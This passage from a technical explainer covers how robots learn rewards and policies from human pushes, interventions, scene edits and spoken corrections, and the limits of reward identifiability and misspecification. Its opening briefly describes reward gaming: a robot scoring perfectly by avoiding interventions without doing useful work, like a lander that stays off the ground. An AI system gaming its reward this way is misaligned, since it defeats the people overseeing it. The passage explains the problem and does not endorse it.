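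RLIF's reward function scores how well the robot avoids interventions. It gives the same penalty whether the person stepped in to prevent a scratched table or an injured hand. A robot can also score perfectly without doing anything useful, like the lunar lander that stayed away from the ground.

### Learning from success

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces HIL-SERL, a system that uses corrections to help a robot earn a reward for completing its task. It keeps demonstrations and corrections in *replay buffers*, which store past experience for a reinforcement learning algorithm to reuse. The algorithm can learn from an action whether the human or the robot chose it. As in Q-OIL, corrections therefore serve as hints, and the reward determines whether the robot keeps following them.

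This kind of training needs few demonstrations. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a newer method with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five real tasks. For each task, a robot arm started with 20 successful demonstrations and then practised while a person corrected it.

Researchers have also begun to train *vision-language-action models* on interventions. These are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe one from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. They pretrained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. Then, for each task, the robot made further attempts, an expert sometimes took over, and people labelled each attempt a success or a failure. The reward is

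- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt,
- −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large number,
- −1 at every other step.

The system trains a value function V on these rewards. For a successful attempt, the value to predict is minus the number of steps left. To judge a stretch of N steps, the system calculates its *advantage*, which measures how much better the stretch went than expected:

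A = −N + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the value function predicts that 100 steps remain at the start of a stretch. If 50 steps later it predicts 40 more, the advantage is −50 − 40 + 100 = 10, so the robot has saved ten steps. If it predicts 70 more, the advantage is −20. The system adds a note to the policy's input on whether the advantage was above a threshold, and trains the policy on both good and bad stretches. When the robot is working, the note is always set to "above the threshold".

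Amin and colleagues make an exception for human corrections, which they always mark as good. They say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee it. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, people left the robot further from success in 30% of takeovers. If Amin and colleagues' operators were as fallible, the policy would learn some harmful movements as good ones.

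The trained robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. They succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except folding a varied set of clothes. On that task and on espresso, they completed more than twice as many attempts per hour as before this stage of training, and failed about half as often. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Training for the box task took two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions.

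After the initial demonstrations, the robot learned to fold T-shirts and shorts with over 90% success from its own labelled attempts, without any corrections. In the conference version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) also trained a policy for this task on demonstrations and corrections alone, and it did worse than the full method.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, apply a stricter test to corrections. They link recorded situations from different attempts if the situations look alike from three cameras and the gripper is in the same state. They then search backwards from the successful endings to find the fewest steps that could lead from each situation to success. A one-second stretch of movement gets more weight in training if it brings the robot closer to success, and none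 if it takes the robot further away, even if a person was in control.

With this method, pretrained models reached 91% success on precise assembly work, including inserting a memory stick and tightening two tiny screws. Each of the four tasks required 100 to 215 demonstrations and 185 to 390 further attempts, some with interventions.

| Method | What the robot learns to do | Where its goal comes from | What the method assumes about people |
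|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copy what people do when they take over | The person's actions | Their recoveries are good |
| Sirius | Copy a weighted mix of human and robot actions | The person's actions and their timing | They react about two seconds after a mistake |
| Predictive preference learning | Favour the person's action over its own | The person's actions | Their correction stays right for several steps |
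| RLIF | Avoid interventions | The person's decision to step in | They step in more often when the robot acts badly |
| HIL-SERL | Complete the task | A success signal | Their corrections sometimes lead to success |
| π\*0.6 | Complete the task quickly | A success label and a time penalty | Their labels are right and their corrections good |
| Li, Yang and colleagues' method | Repeat movements that bring success closer | A success label | Their labels are right |

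### What the success label leaves out

Like other written rewards, a success label gives no weight to anything it omits. Physical Intelligence's reward, applied to the mug, is almost the same as the engineer's original rule. If both paths deliver the mug, the high path scores −5 and the low path −6, because the low path takes one second longer and no other difference between them affects the score.

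A broken mug would count as a failure, but that may not teach the robot to be careful. Suppose the mug slips on one trip in a thousand and breaks only if it falls from the high path. The high path then scores about −5 − C/1000 on average, so the robot should still prefer it unless C is above 1,000. The mug also has a 55% chance of never slipping in a round of 600 attempts, which would leave the robot with no evidence of the danger.

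Corrections might not solve this. If an expert takes over and carries the mug low, the system marks the movement as good. But when the robot later carries the mug low by itself, the value function may mark the movement as bad because it takes a second longer.

A person's label can reflect more than whether the robot finished the job. Amin and colleagues' raters judged each attempt on several criteria. An espresso counted as a failure if the robot spilled the coffee or dropped the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the grounds), and the criteria for boxes included damage. A human rater can also recognise a badly folded shirt without defining one mathematically. But a robot that makes perfect coffee while swinging its arm close to a customer's face would pass unless someone had added a criterion for that.

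In one experiment, a robot learned a preference from labels marking each attempt as a success or failure. Amin and colleagues wanted T-shirts folded with the collar centred and facing up, which the robot often got wrong from one difficult starting position. They made this a condition of success, and after two rounds of 600 attempts the robot succeeded 97% of the time. No one corrected it during those attempts. It learned through reinforcement learning, using a reward that someone had rewritten after noticing the problem.

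The assembly tasks have narrower labels. Li, Yang and colleagues count a memory stick as inserted when it is fully in and the latch has locked, no matter how hard the robot pressed. They acknowledge that their method doesn't account for force or the risk of collision, so the shortest route to success may not be the safest.

The usual measures of performance can miss such problems too. *ReF-HIL* evaluates efficiency, human intervention and success without help. *ARMADA* (2025), a system that detects failures automatically and calls for human help, cut its intervention rate by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of evaluation, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. This saves labour, but people may also intervene less because they have stopped noticing a fault or have come to tolerate it. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends reporting the number of safety incidents alongside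 success and intervention rates.

### What would an explicit reward add?

An explicit reward can carry over to new scenes, as the mug arm's height penalty does to a second table, whereas a policy has to respond to the new situation as it did to a similar old one. Pretraining helps with this, and Physical Intelligence's robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. But most of the robot's measured results come from the setting where it had practised, and Li, Yang and colleagues say their method generalises poorly to situations outside its data.

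A reward is also easier to inspect than a policy, because an engineer can read the weight on height directly. A policy spreads the same preference across billions of parameters. Amin and colleagues can plot their value function over an attempt and see it drop when the robot crumples a shirt, but the plot shows only expected progress towards success, not the person's other preferences.

When a preference changes, a robot with an explicit reward can replan immediately, as the mug arm does mid-movement. Physical Intelligence's policy needs another round of training, which took an average of about 200 hours of computing on a high-end chip.

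These advantages depend on having suitable features and a planner that can use them. That is feasible for the height of a mug, but it is hard to specify the features of a well-folded shirt or predict how the cloth will move. Direct policy learning works from camera images and avoids both problems. It also doesn't need a rationality parameter or a model of how a push spreads along a path. It still makes assumptions about people, as the table shows, but they are simpler. In methods that allow it, a success signal can also expose a bad correction.

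There is little experimental evidence on which approach makes better use of the same corrections. The closest comparison is Losey and colleagues' simulation of a cup near a laptop, in which updating the reward weights worked better than bending the path. The task's known features and easy planning problem favoured updating the reward.

Experiments with larger policies have tested handwritten rewards and rewards learned from complete demonstrations, rather than rewards inferred from interventions. Liu and colleagues gave a reinforcement learning algorithm the data from Sirius and a handwritten reward of 1 for success, 0.25 during interventions and −0.25 just before them. It did worse than Sirius, which shows that values are hard to learn from such data. Cai and colleagues tested GAIL, which trains a classifier to tell human behaviour from the robot's and uses its output as a reward. GAIL learned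 from complete demonstrations and reached only 14% success after a million steps.

Li, Yang and colleagues compared their graph with four learned models that estimate a robot's progress. The graph correctly classified all 30 failed attempts as failures, while the learned models did so for between 1 and 14. Each model had a different kind of training data, so the comparison was not controlled. All of them estimated progress on the task rather than a person's preferences.

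A fairer test would give the same interventions to a robot that infers a reward and one that updates its policy, move both to a new scene, and count the corrections each still needs. The robot that infers a reward should do better if the person cares about something it can already measure, such as height, while the one that updates its policy should do better if the person cares about something visible in the camera images that nobody has defined a feature for.

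## What if a correction has several explanations?

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug across a desk, and its planned path passes over a laptop with an empty cup beside it. Someone pushes the arm sideways. The new path is longer and keeps the mug farther from both the laptop and the cup. The person may care about the laptop, the cup or both, and the push looks the same in each case.

More pushes of the same kind don't settle the question. If each push is independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives

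P(laptop | n pushes) / P(cup | n pushes) = P(laptop) / P(cup) × [P(push | laptop) / P(push | cup)]ⁿ

When both explanations make the push equally likely, the bracket equals 1, and so does every power of it. Suppose the robot starts with a 40% probability that the person cares about the laptop, 20% that they care about the cup and 40% that they care about neither. A push is 80% likely if they care about either object and 20% likely if they care about neither. After one push, the probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14%. After five pushes, they are 66.6%, 33.3% and less than 0.1%. It is now almost certain that one of the objects matters, but the laptop is still twice as likely as the cup.

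A correction in a different scene can change those odds. If someone takes the laptop away and the person still pushes the arm away from the cup, that push is 80% likely if the person cares about the cup and 20% likely if the person cares about the laptop. The odds shift from 2:1 in favour of the laptop to 2:1 in favour of the cup.

The mug arm doesn't keep these probabilities. Its update rule would give more weight to distance from both objects and penalise path length a little less. That works well enough on this desk, but on another desk the arm might pass closer to a laptop to avoid an empty cup.

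### Updating one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues tried to reduce this unintended learning by assuming that a person means to change only one feature at any moment. Changing the weight θᵢ slightly would change the robot's best path, and with it the feature totals, in some direction Jᵢ. Someone who wanted to fix only that weight would ideally change the features in the same direction. People are imprecise, so the observation model is

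P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · ΔΦ|)

where ΔΦ is the difference in feature totals between the corrected path and the planned one. The robot picks the feature i that makes this probability highest and updates only its weight.

Calculating Jᵢ during a push would take too long, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then simply picks the feature that changed most. In the earlier worked example, the weights on height and length were (−0.1, −1.0), the push changed the features by (−3, +0.5), and α was 0.1. Height changed more, so

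θ_new = (−0.1 + 0.1 × (−3), −1.0) = (−0.4, −1.0)

The weight on height changes as much as it did before, but the arm keeps its full penalty on length. The corrected path now scores −7.5 and the planned one −8.2.

The simplification fails for the laptop and the cup because they stand side by side, and a larger weight on either one would move the path away from both. The robot will attribute the correction entirely to whichever distance grew more, even if the difference was only a few millimetres.

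In a simulation, a clumsy person tended to pull the mug towards their own body while lowering it. This person corrected the robot on an average of 3.56 time steps when it updated only one feature, compared with 5.24 when it updated every feature. The two versions behaved identically with a simulated person who made perfect corrections.

Losey and colleagues then had 12 people correct a real seven-joint arm that was carrying a cup. In one task, only the weight on the cup's height was wrong. In the other, the weight on its angle was wrong too. Every participant did both tasks with both versions of the rule.

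When both weights were wrong, updating one feature at a time produced final weights significantly closer to the true ones than updating every feature did. When only height was wrong, it brought the cup's learned angle closer to the desired one but left the learned height further off. The height may have been further off because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot updated only the angle.

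In both tasks, the one-feature rule changed weights in the wrong direction less often, and people reported having to undo fewer mistakes. They knew which version they were using and how it worked, which may have influenced their ratings. Their corrections didn't take significantly less time or force.

The rule also fails when someone deliberately changes two things with one push, because the robot ignores the smaller change. If an accidental change is larger than the intended one, the robot learns only from the accidental change. Updating every feature would at least have taught it something about what the person meant.

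### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, have the person change the scene instead of the robot's motion. Their method, FERRET, replays the same motion while the person moves objects until that motion is acceptable. If the person slides the laptop out from under the arm's path and leaves the cup alone, the length of the path, the arm's posture and its distance from the cup all stay the same, so only the laptop's position can explain the edit.

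The robot learns from *traces*, sequences that run from an unacceptable arrangement to an acceptable one. It trains a neural network to give each step of a trace a lower penalty than the step before. In the most reliable version, the network's input includes the position of the robot's hand relative to each object, and the object's type and properties, such as whether it is fragile. Moving a laptop 20 cm to the left then changes the input in the same way as moving the hand 20 cm to the right, so the network can learn from either kind of correction.

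Ngui and colleagues tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that didn't matter. When trained on traces in which the robot moved, all the networks learned to avoid the area where the two objects had originally stood, rather than the laptop itself. When trained on traces in which the laptop moved, the network given relative positions learned a penalty close to the true one. Two others, which had to learn the spatial relations, penalised too wide an area. A fourth, from an earlier method, didn't link the penalty to the laptop at all.

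People can also edit the scene to express preferences that they can't express by pushing the robot. If someone wants the cup on the desk farther from the laptop, moving the robot's arm doesn't change that distance.

The evidence is preliminary because the researchers generated all the traces themselves and left a user study to future work. Real people may also move objects they don't care about. If someone clears both the laptop and the cup off the desk, the original ambiguity returns. Rearranging objects is also easiest in a virtual scene like the one the researchers built, and a person correcting a robot can't move obstacles such as walls or pedestrians.

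### Saying why

Most people would find it easier to say "mind the laptop" while pushing. In QuickLAP, the system by Abi Nader and colleagues, a language model receives the words, a description of the scene and the feature changes caused by the push. It marks the features that the person seems to be talking about, proposes a change μ in each weight, and states its confidence. For each feature, the update can be written as

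θ_new = θ_old + K × (v × ΔΦ + μ), where K = p / (p + v)

Here v is the variance of the language model's proposal, which is small when the model is confident. The variance of the robot's prior, p, determines how easily a weight can move. It is large for the marked features and tiny for all others. When v is very large, the formula becomes the push-only rule with p as its learning rate. When v is close to zero, the weight changes by μ and the push has little effect.

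Suppose the push increases the distance from both the laptop and the cup by 2 units. With a learning rate of 0.1, the push-only rule raises both weights by 0.2. Suppose the person also mentions the laptop, and the language model outputs a proposed increase of 0.6 for the laptop's weight. If p and v are both 0.1 for the laptop, its weight rises by 0.5 × (0.1 × 2 + 0.6) = 0.4. If the cup has p = 0.001, v = 10 and μ = 0, its weight rises by only 0.002.

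In a simulated drive past a traffic cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with pushes alone, 0.30 when the language model only marked the relevant features, and 0.08 with the full method. Leaving the push out of the update made little difference in most of the simulations, since the language model's input still included the push's effects.

The push mattered more with real people. When 15 non-experts taught a simulated car, they often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any of the car's features. The full method learned more accurate weights than pushes alone (p = 0.040) or language alone (p = 0.015). Participants ranked it highest but didn't find it significantly easier to use. It took about 3 to 6 seconds to record and transcribe the speech and call the language model twice, so a driver would have to deal with an urgent hazard by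 steering.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, apply a similar idea to complete demonstrations. Their robot describes a scene with 19 numbers, such as the coordinates of its hand, a laptop and a person. A language model reads an instruction and marks the numbers that matter. The robot then trains a neural network to fit the demonstrations while keeping this extra penalty low:

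Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

mⱼ is 1 if the language model marked number j and 0 if it didn't, and r(s) is the reward in state s. The network therefore loses points if its reward changes when only an irrelevant number does. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but one wrong mark could then hide something the robot needs. That simpler version did poorly with the language model's marks. A method that used the instructions without marking anything needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well as Masked IRL.

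The language model can also fill in a vague instruction such as "Stay away" by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time in a test where the person always cared about exactly one of three things: the table, the laptop or the human. If a demonstration avoids several objects, the language model is supposed to list every possibility, so "Stay away" would remain ambiguous if the demonstration avoided a laptop and a cup that were side by side.

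A language model may resolve such a case through common sense, since most people worry more about laptops than about empty cups. This assumption changes the prior odds in Bayes' rule, and it will mislead the robot if the cup is an heirloom. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that uses typed corrections to decide which features belong in the reward and removes those that seem irrelevant. Twelve people who tried it in simulation felt it understood their intent better than two simpler methods did. But the paper acknowledges that FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences and fails for personal or counterintuitive ones.

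The robot can also ask for demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), it first names the feature it is unsure about. The paper's user study compares this with requests that give no explanation and with requests that follow a display of the robot's current behaviour. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study tests whether a correct explanation helps people teach. It doesn't measure how often a robot would identify the right feature by itself.

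### What unlimited data would leave open

Some ambiguity would remain even if people never made accidental changes and the robot could watch them forever. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. The noisily rational model excludes this *degenerate* reward when people behave consistently, because people with that reward would choose at random. But the model's predictions depend only on the product of β and the reward, so if β is unknown, doubling every reward and halving β leaves them unchanged.

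Other changes are harder to notice. Give every position of the arm a number h, called its *potential*, with h = 0 at the goal. Then add γh(next position) − h(current position) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount. This is called *potential shaping*, and it never changes which policy is best. Suppose there is no discounting and h is 3 at the start, 5 halfway along the high path and 2 halfway along the low one. The additions are

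- high path: (5 − 3) + (0 − 5) = −3
- low path: (2 − 3) + (0 − 2) = −3

Both paths lose 3 points, so their ranking stays the same. But an engineer who read the new reward would see a 2-point bonus for lifting the mug and might conclude that the person likes it high. A weighted sum of height and length is too simple to represent most changes of this kind, but a neural network can represent them easily.

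Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains when a robot has unlimited data and a correct model of the person, including β:

| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational behaviour, with every equally good action shown | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best |
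| Noisily rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and how the reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons between complete trips | Potential shaping with the same h at every starting point, and rewards for steps the robot can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons between any pieces of trips | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

People's mistakes can reveal how much more they value one option than another. Someone who never errs always picks the better of two trips, whether it is better by 1 point or by 100. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, someone who picks the better trip 73% of the time must value it about 1 point more. This inference holds only if people's mistakes follow the model's formula exactly, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely.

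Much of this ambiguity is harmless. If all the candidate rewards lead to the same best policy, the robot doesn't need to know which is true. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data are enough to find the best policy in the environment where the robot learned. Error-free comparisons are an exception when actions have uncertain outcomes. If the robot knows only that someone prefers a clean desk to a wet one, and a wet one to a broken laptop, it can't tell what risk of a broken laptop they would accept to avoid a wet desk.

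The ambiguity becomes dangerous when the robot moves to a new environment. Suppose that moving fast spills the coffee half the time. A sensible reward gives 0 points for a clean trip and −10 for a spill, and an absurd one gives the reverse. Both average −5, so they predict identical behaviour from a noisily rational person. With a better mug that spills only 10% of the time, moving fast is worth −1 under the sensible reward and −9 under the absurd one. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward for an action can take any value in the new environment if the probabilities of the action's outcomes have changed. The proof applies only to rewards that depend on what happens after an action, not to those that depend only on the current situation and the action taken.

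### Preference or mistake?

In all of these results, the robot knows how people turn preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including the person's skills and biases. The robot sees only the resulting behaviour. Someone who always pushes the mug down could be any of these people:

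| How the person acts | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Chooses what they like best | A low mug |
| Chooses what they like least | A high mug |
| Pushes down whatever they want | Nothing in particular |
| Takes whichever action is most rewarding at that moment | To perform exactly the actions they perform |

Every row fits all the pushes. The same four constructions also fit a person's behaviour in every possible situation, so no further observation can rule them out. In the noisily rational formula, the person who chooses what they like least has a negative β and the opposite reward. The two minus signs cancel, so the likelihood is the same as for the sensible explanation, and no number of pushes changes the odds between them. An engineer rules this person out by deciding that β must be positive.

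If a robot couldn't rule out any of these explanations, any policy it followed could perform very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that for any policy, there is some possible reward under which the robot's regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. They argue that this doesn't help, for three reasons:

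1. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so a description of the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The person who pushes down whatever they want needs hardly more than that: a list of the actions and an instruction to ignore the reward. This makes the empty explanation one of the simplest available.
2. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols, so simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.
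3. The sensible explanation is probably longer than the empty one because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full description would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann present the third point as a conjecture. They also concede that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and that someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. But the inventor would already need to know that explanation.

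The same argument applies to spoken reasons, because speaking is behaviour too. "Mind the laptop" is evidence of concern for the laptop only if people usually mean what they say.

In practice, the difficulty comes from ordinary errors, since nobody is likely to program a robot to treat people's choices as the opposite of what they want. Someone who keeps pushing the robot's arm away from a laptop may value the laptop highly, or may think the arm drops mugs far more often than it does. The pushes could be identical, but in the second case the person might prefer the shorter route if they knew the real risk.

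### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

An engineer can avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming a particular planner, such as the noisily rational model, but that model is only an approximation. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) began a mathematical analysis of how far behaviour can differ from the standard models before a robot draws false conclusions about the reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) extended the analysis to how large the errors in the inferred reward can be, and found that a very slight mistake in the model can lead to a very large one.

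An example with discounting shows how this can happen. Suppose a person can reach a goal worth 10 points in 10 steps by passing over a laptop, or in 30 steps by going around it. Keeping the laptop safe is worth x points to them on arrival. If the person discounts each step by 5%, they take the short route as long as

0.95¹⁰ × 10 > 0.95³⁰ × (10 + x)

which means x is below 17.9. A robot that assumes a discount of 1% replaces 0.95 with 0.99 and concludes that x is below 2.2. The robot has misjudged the discount by four percentage points, and it may now undervalue the laptop by a factor of eight. More demonstrations of the same choice would only make it more confident.

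The engineer can also be wrong about which actions were open to the person. Someone sitting beside the cup may only be able to reach the arm from that side, so they pull it towards the cup even though they would rather push it away. A robot that assumes they could have moved it in any direction may infer that they like having the mug near the cup. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes earlier work in which errors about the available choices were sometimes catastrophic. It also warns against judging such errors by the numerical distance between two rewards. Potential shaping can change a reward's values greatly without changing the best policy, and small differences between rewards can lead to quite different behaviour.

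These theorems describe what can go wrong for very general rewards, and they don't predict how often it will happen to a robot arm whose reward has two or three features. But they do mean an engineer can't assume that a nearly correct model of the person will produce a nearly correct reward.

### How much does a robot have to assume?

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people as well, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them will be enough for a robot to learn the rest from data. They mention an early attempt in which a flexible model of human planning starts out noisily rational and then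 adapts to a person's systematic errors.

The assumptions for the mug arm could be fairly modest: people choose what they prefer more often than what they don't, usually mean what they say, and rarely move objects irrelevant to their complaint. The first assumption rules out a person who wants the opposite of what they choose. Under all three assumptions, a push, a remark and an edit to the scene can each correct for the weaknesses of the others.

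Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that using two kinds of data leaves less ambiguity than using either alone if each resolves an ambiguity that the other doesn't. They add that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same, so data from several environments may help more than another kind of feedback from the same one. In the laptop and cup example, this means watching the person at a desk where the two objects are apart.

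Varied feedback helps less when the same mistake affects all of it. Someone who overestimates how often the arm drops mugs will push it away from the laptop, tell it to mind the laptop and move the laptop out of its way. Because the three signals agree, a robot that combines them will become very confident that it should stay well away from the laptop. The robot's operator could check whether the person is mistaken by showing them how often the arm has dropped mugs and seeing whether they still object. But this test works only if people change their behaviour when they learn that a fear was exaggerated.

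## What if the person cares about something the robot cannot represent?

In the laptop and cup examples, the robot could at least represent the right explanation. Suppose instead that the arm's reward function has only two features, path length and distance from the laptop, and someone pushes the mug down towards the table. They care about the mug's height, which no weighting of those two features can express. The set of reward functions a robot can represent is its *hypothesis space*, and *misspecification* is when the person's true reward function lies outside it.

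The mug arm still updates its reward estimate after this push. In the earlier worked example, the push changed the total height by −3 and the path length by +0.5. Without a height feature, the update rule uses only the change in length and moves the weight on length from −1.0 to −0.95, as if the person had asked for a longer trip. If they keep pushing the mug down, the arm penalizes detours less and less but never learns to stay low.

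### Why keeping track of uncertainty doesn't help

A more careful robot keeps a probability for every candidate reward. But Bayes' rule makes those probabilities add up to 1, so the robot only compares the candidates with each other and assigns no probability to all of them being wrong.

Suppose the person can push the arm onto any of three paths, and the robot has two candidate rewards:

| Path | Score if only length matters | Score if only the laptop matters |
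|---|---|---|
| High and direct | 0 | −3 |
| High, around the laptop | −2 | 0 |
| Low | −3 | −2 |

The person picks the low path, which is the longest and passes slightly farther from the laptop than the direct one. Suppose the robot starts with 50% on each candidate and assumes a β of 5. Someone who cared only about the laptop would choose the low path about once in 22,000 times, and someone who cared only about length about once in 3.3 million. Both candidates explain the choice poorly, but it is 148 times more likely if the person cares about the laptop, so the robot now assigns a 99.3% probability to that candidate.

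Cautious planning doesn't solve this either. A robot that plans for the worst case among its candidate rewards, as in inverse reward design, will still carry the mug high because none of them penalises height.

### Treating β as unknown

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed that the robot should infer β from the person's behaviour instead of fixing it in advance. If the person's actions look random under every candidate reward, the robot probably hasn't understood what they want. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint belief b about the weights and β, and updates it after each human input u:

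b_new(θ, β) = P(u | θ, β) × b(θ, β) / Σ P(u | θ′, β′) × b(θ′, β′)

The weights have a fixed overall size, so that the robot can compare values of β.

In the three-path example, let β be 0.1, 1 or 5, with all six combinations of β and reward equally likely at the start. After the push onto the low path, the probabilities are:

| β | Only length matters | Only the laptop matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.8% | 41.8% |
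| 1 | 5.5% | 14.9% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The lowest β is now the most probable one under both rewards. The 2020 paper suggests raising an alarm when the most probable β is below some threshold for every θ. Even without an alarm, the robot has learned little from the push, which raised the total probability of the laptop reward only from 50% to 57%. If the person had pushed the arm around the laptop instead, that probability would have risen to 84%, and the most probable β for the laptop reward would have been 5.

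This calculation is too slow for a robot with many possible weights and a person's hand on its arm. For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from the person's effort. The robot works out how the push changed its features, then searches for the smallest push u\* that would have changed them in the same way:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of joints and λ is the cost of effort. With seven joints and λ = 1, a push of strength 5 gives a β̂ of 3.5 if a strength of 4.9 would have been enough, and 0.17 if a strength of 2 would have been enough. If someone pushes the mug down and the path gets longer, but a light sideways nudge would have lengthened it just as much, they probably weren't trying to change the length.

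The robot then applies a weakened version of the usual update:

θ_new = θ_old + α × w × (Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

w is the estimated probability that the robot's features can explain the push. At w = 1 this is the original rule, and at w = 0 the robot learns nothing. With w at 0.1, the weight on length in the earlier example moves only to −0.995.

To calculate w, the robot needs examples of β̂ from pushes its features can explain and pushes they can't. The researchers collected these by telling people what to correct. They also had to tune a noise setting by hand, and if that setting is far too high or low, the robot goes back to learning from every push.

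### Tests on a real arm

For the 2020 paper, 12 people guided a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right weights with a high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
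| Keep the cup away from their body | No | A low β under every candidate |
| Keep the cup away from their body, from another starting position | No | For some demonstrations, a high β for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

The method failed to detect the missing feature in some of the demonstrations from the other starting position, because the path that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. The robot could explain these demonstrations well, but wrongly, as attempts to avoid the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because other demonstrations did not avoid the laptop.

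The table feature caused a different problem. It added up the cup's height over the whole path, so the best demonstration drops straight to the table and then moves along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot treated as noise. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. A clumsy push meant to correct a feature the robot knows can also produce a low β̂.

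In a separate experiment, 12 other people each made single corrections to the cup's angle, its height or its distance from their body. The robot did not learn from these. The researchers calculated afterwards what β̂ would have been with and without the relevant feature, and it was significantly higher with it (p = 0.0017).

They then let the arm learn during the task. Twelve participants, ten with technical backgrounds, corrected a cup that was too high or tilted. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were trying to correct. Everyone used both the original rule and the new one, without knowing how either worked. When the feature was missing, the new rule gave significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), measured here as the gap between the features of the actual and the desired motion. When the feature was present, the two rules did about equally well (p = 0.9991).

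Neither rule could learn a preference that the robot had no feature for, but the new rule did less damage to the rest of the movement. Consistent with this, survey participants reported significantly less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046), but they didn't find that the robot understood the task better or did it more as they wanted.

Bobu and colleagues concede a more basic limitation: in a rich hypothesis space, some candidate reward will nearly always explain a push fairly well, so the robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise in the person's behaviour. Only a large and varied set of inputs could show that no single candidate explains them all. Replacing three features with a large neural network would therefore let the robot represent more preferences, but make it harder to detect the preferences it still can't represent.

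### What to do after the alarm

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask what they meant, while one that receives only occasional corrections could ignore those it can't explain. Ignoring them is reasonable if the worst outcome is a mug carried too high. But β̂ measures how well the robot can explain a push, not how much the push matters. If someone shoves the arm away from their face and the robot has no feature for distance to people, it may discard a correction that is important for their safety.

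The robot could also switch to a richer hypothesis space and ask for full demonstrations. It might then learn the missing preference, but it would have to infer both which features matter and how much they matter from the same few demonstrations. Someone who carries a cup around a laptop may also keep it upright and follow a curved path, and a neural network could learn any of these as the intended preference.

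### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks the person about the feature itself. The person gives *feature traces*, which are movements from where the feature is high to where it is low. To teach height, they might start with the robot's hand far above the table and lower it to the surface. To teach closeness to a laptop, they would start with the hand directly above the laptop and move it away until they were comfortable with the distance, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights.

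A neural network φ learns to give each state a feature value. It uses the noisily rational formula with feature values in place of rewards:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

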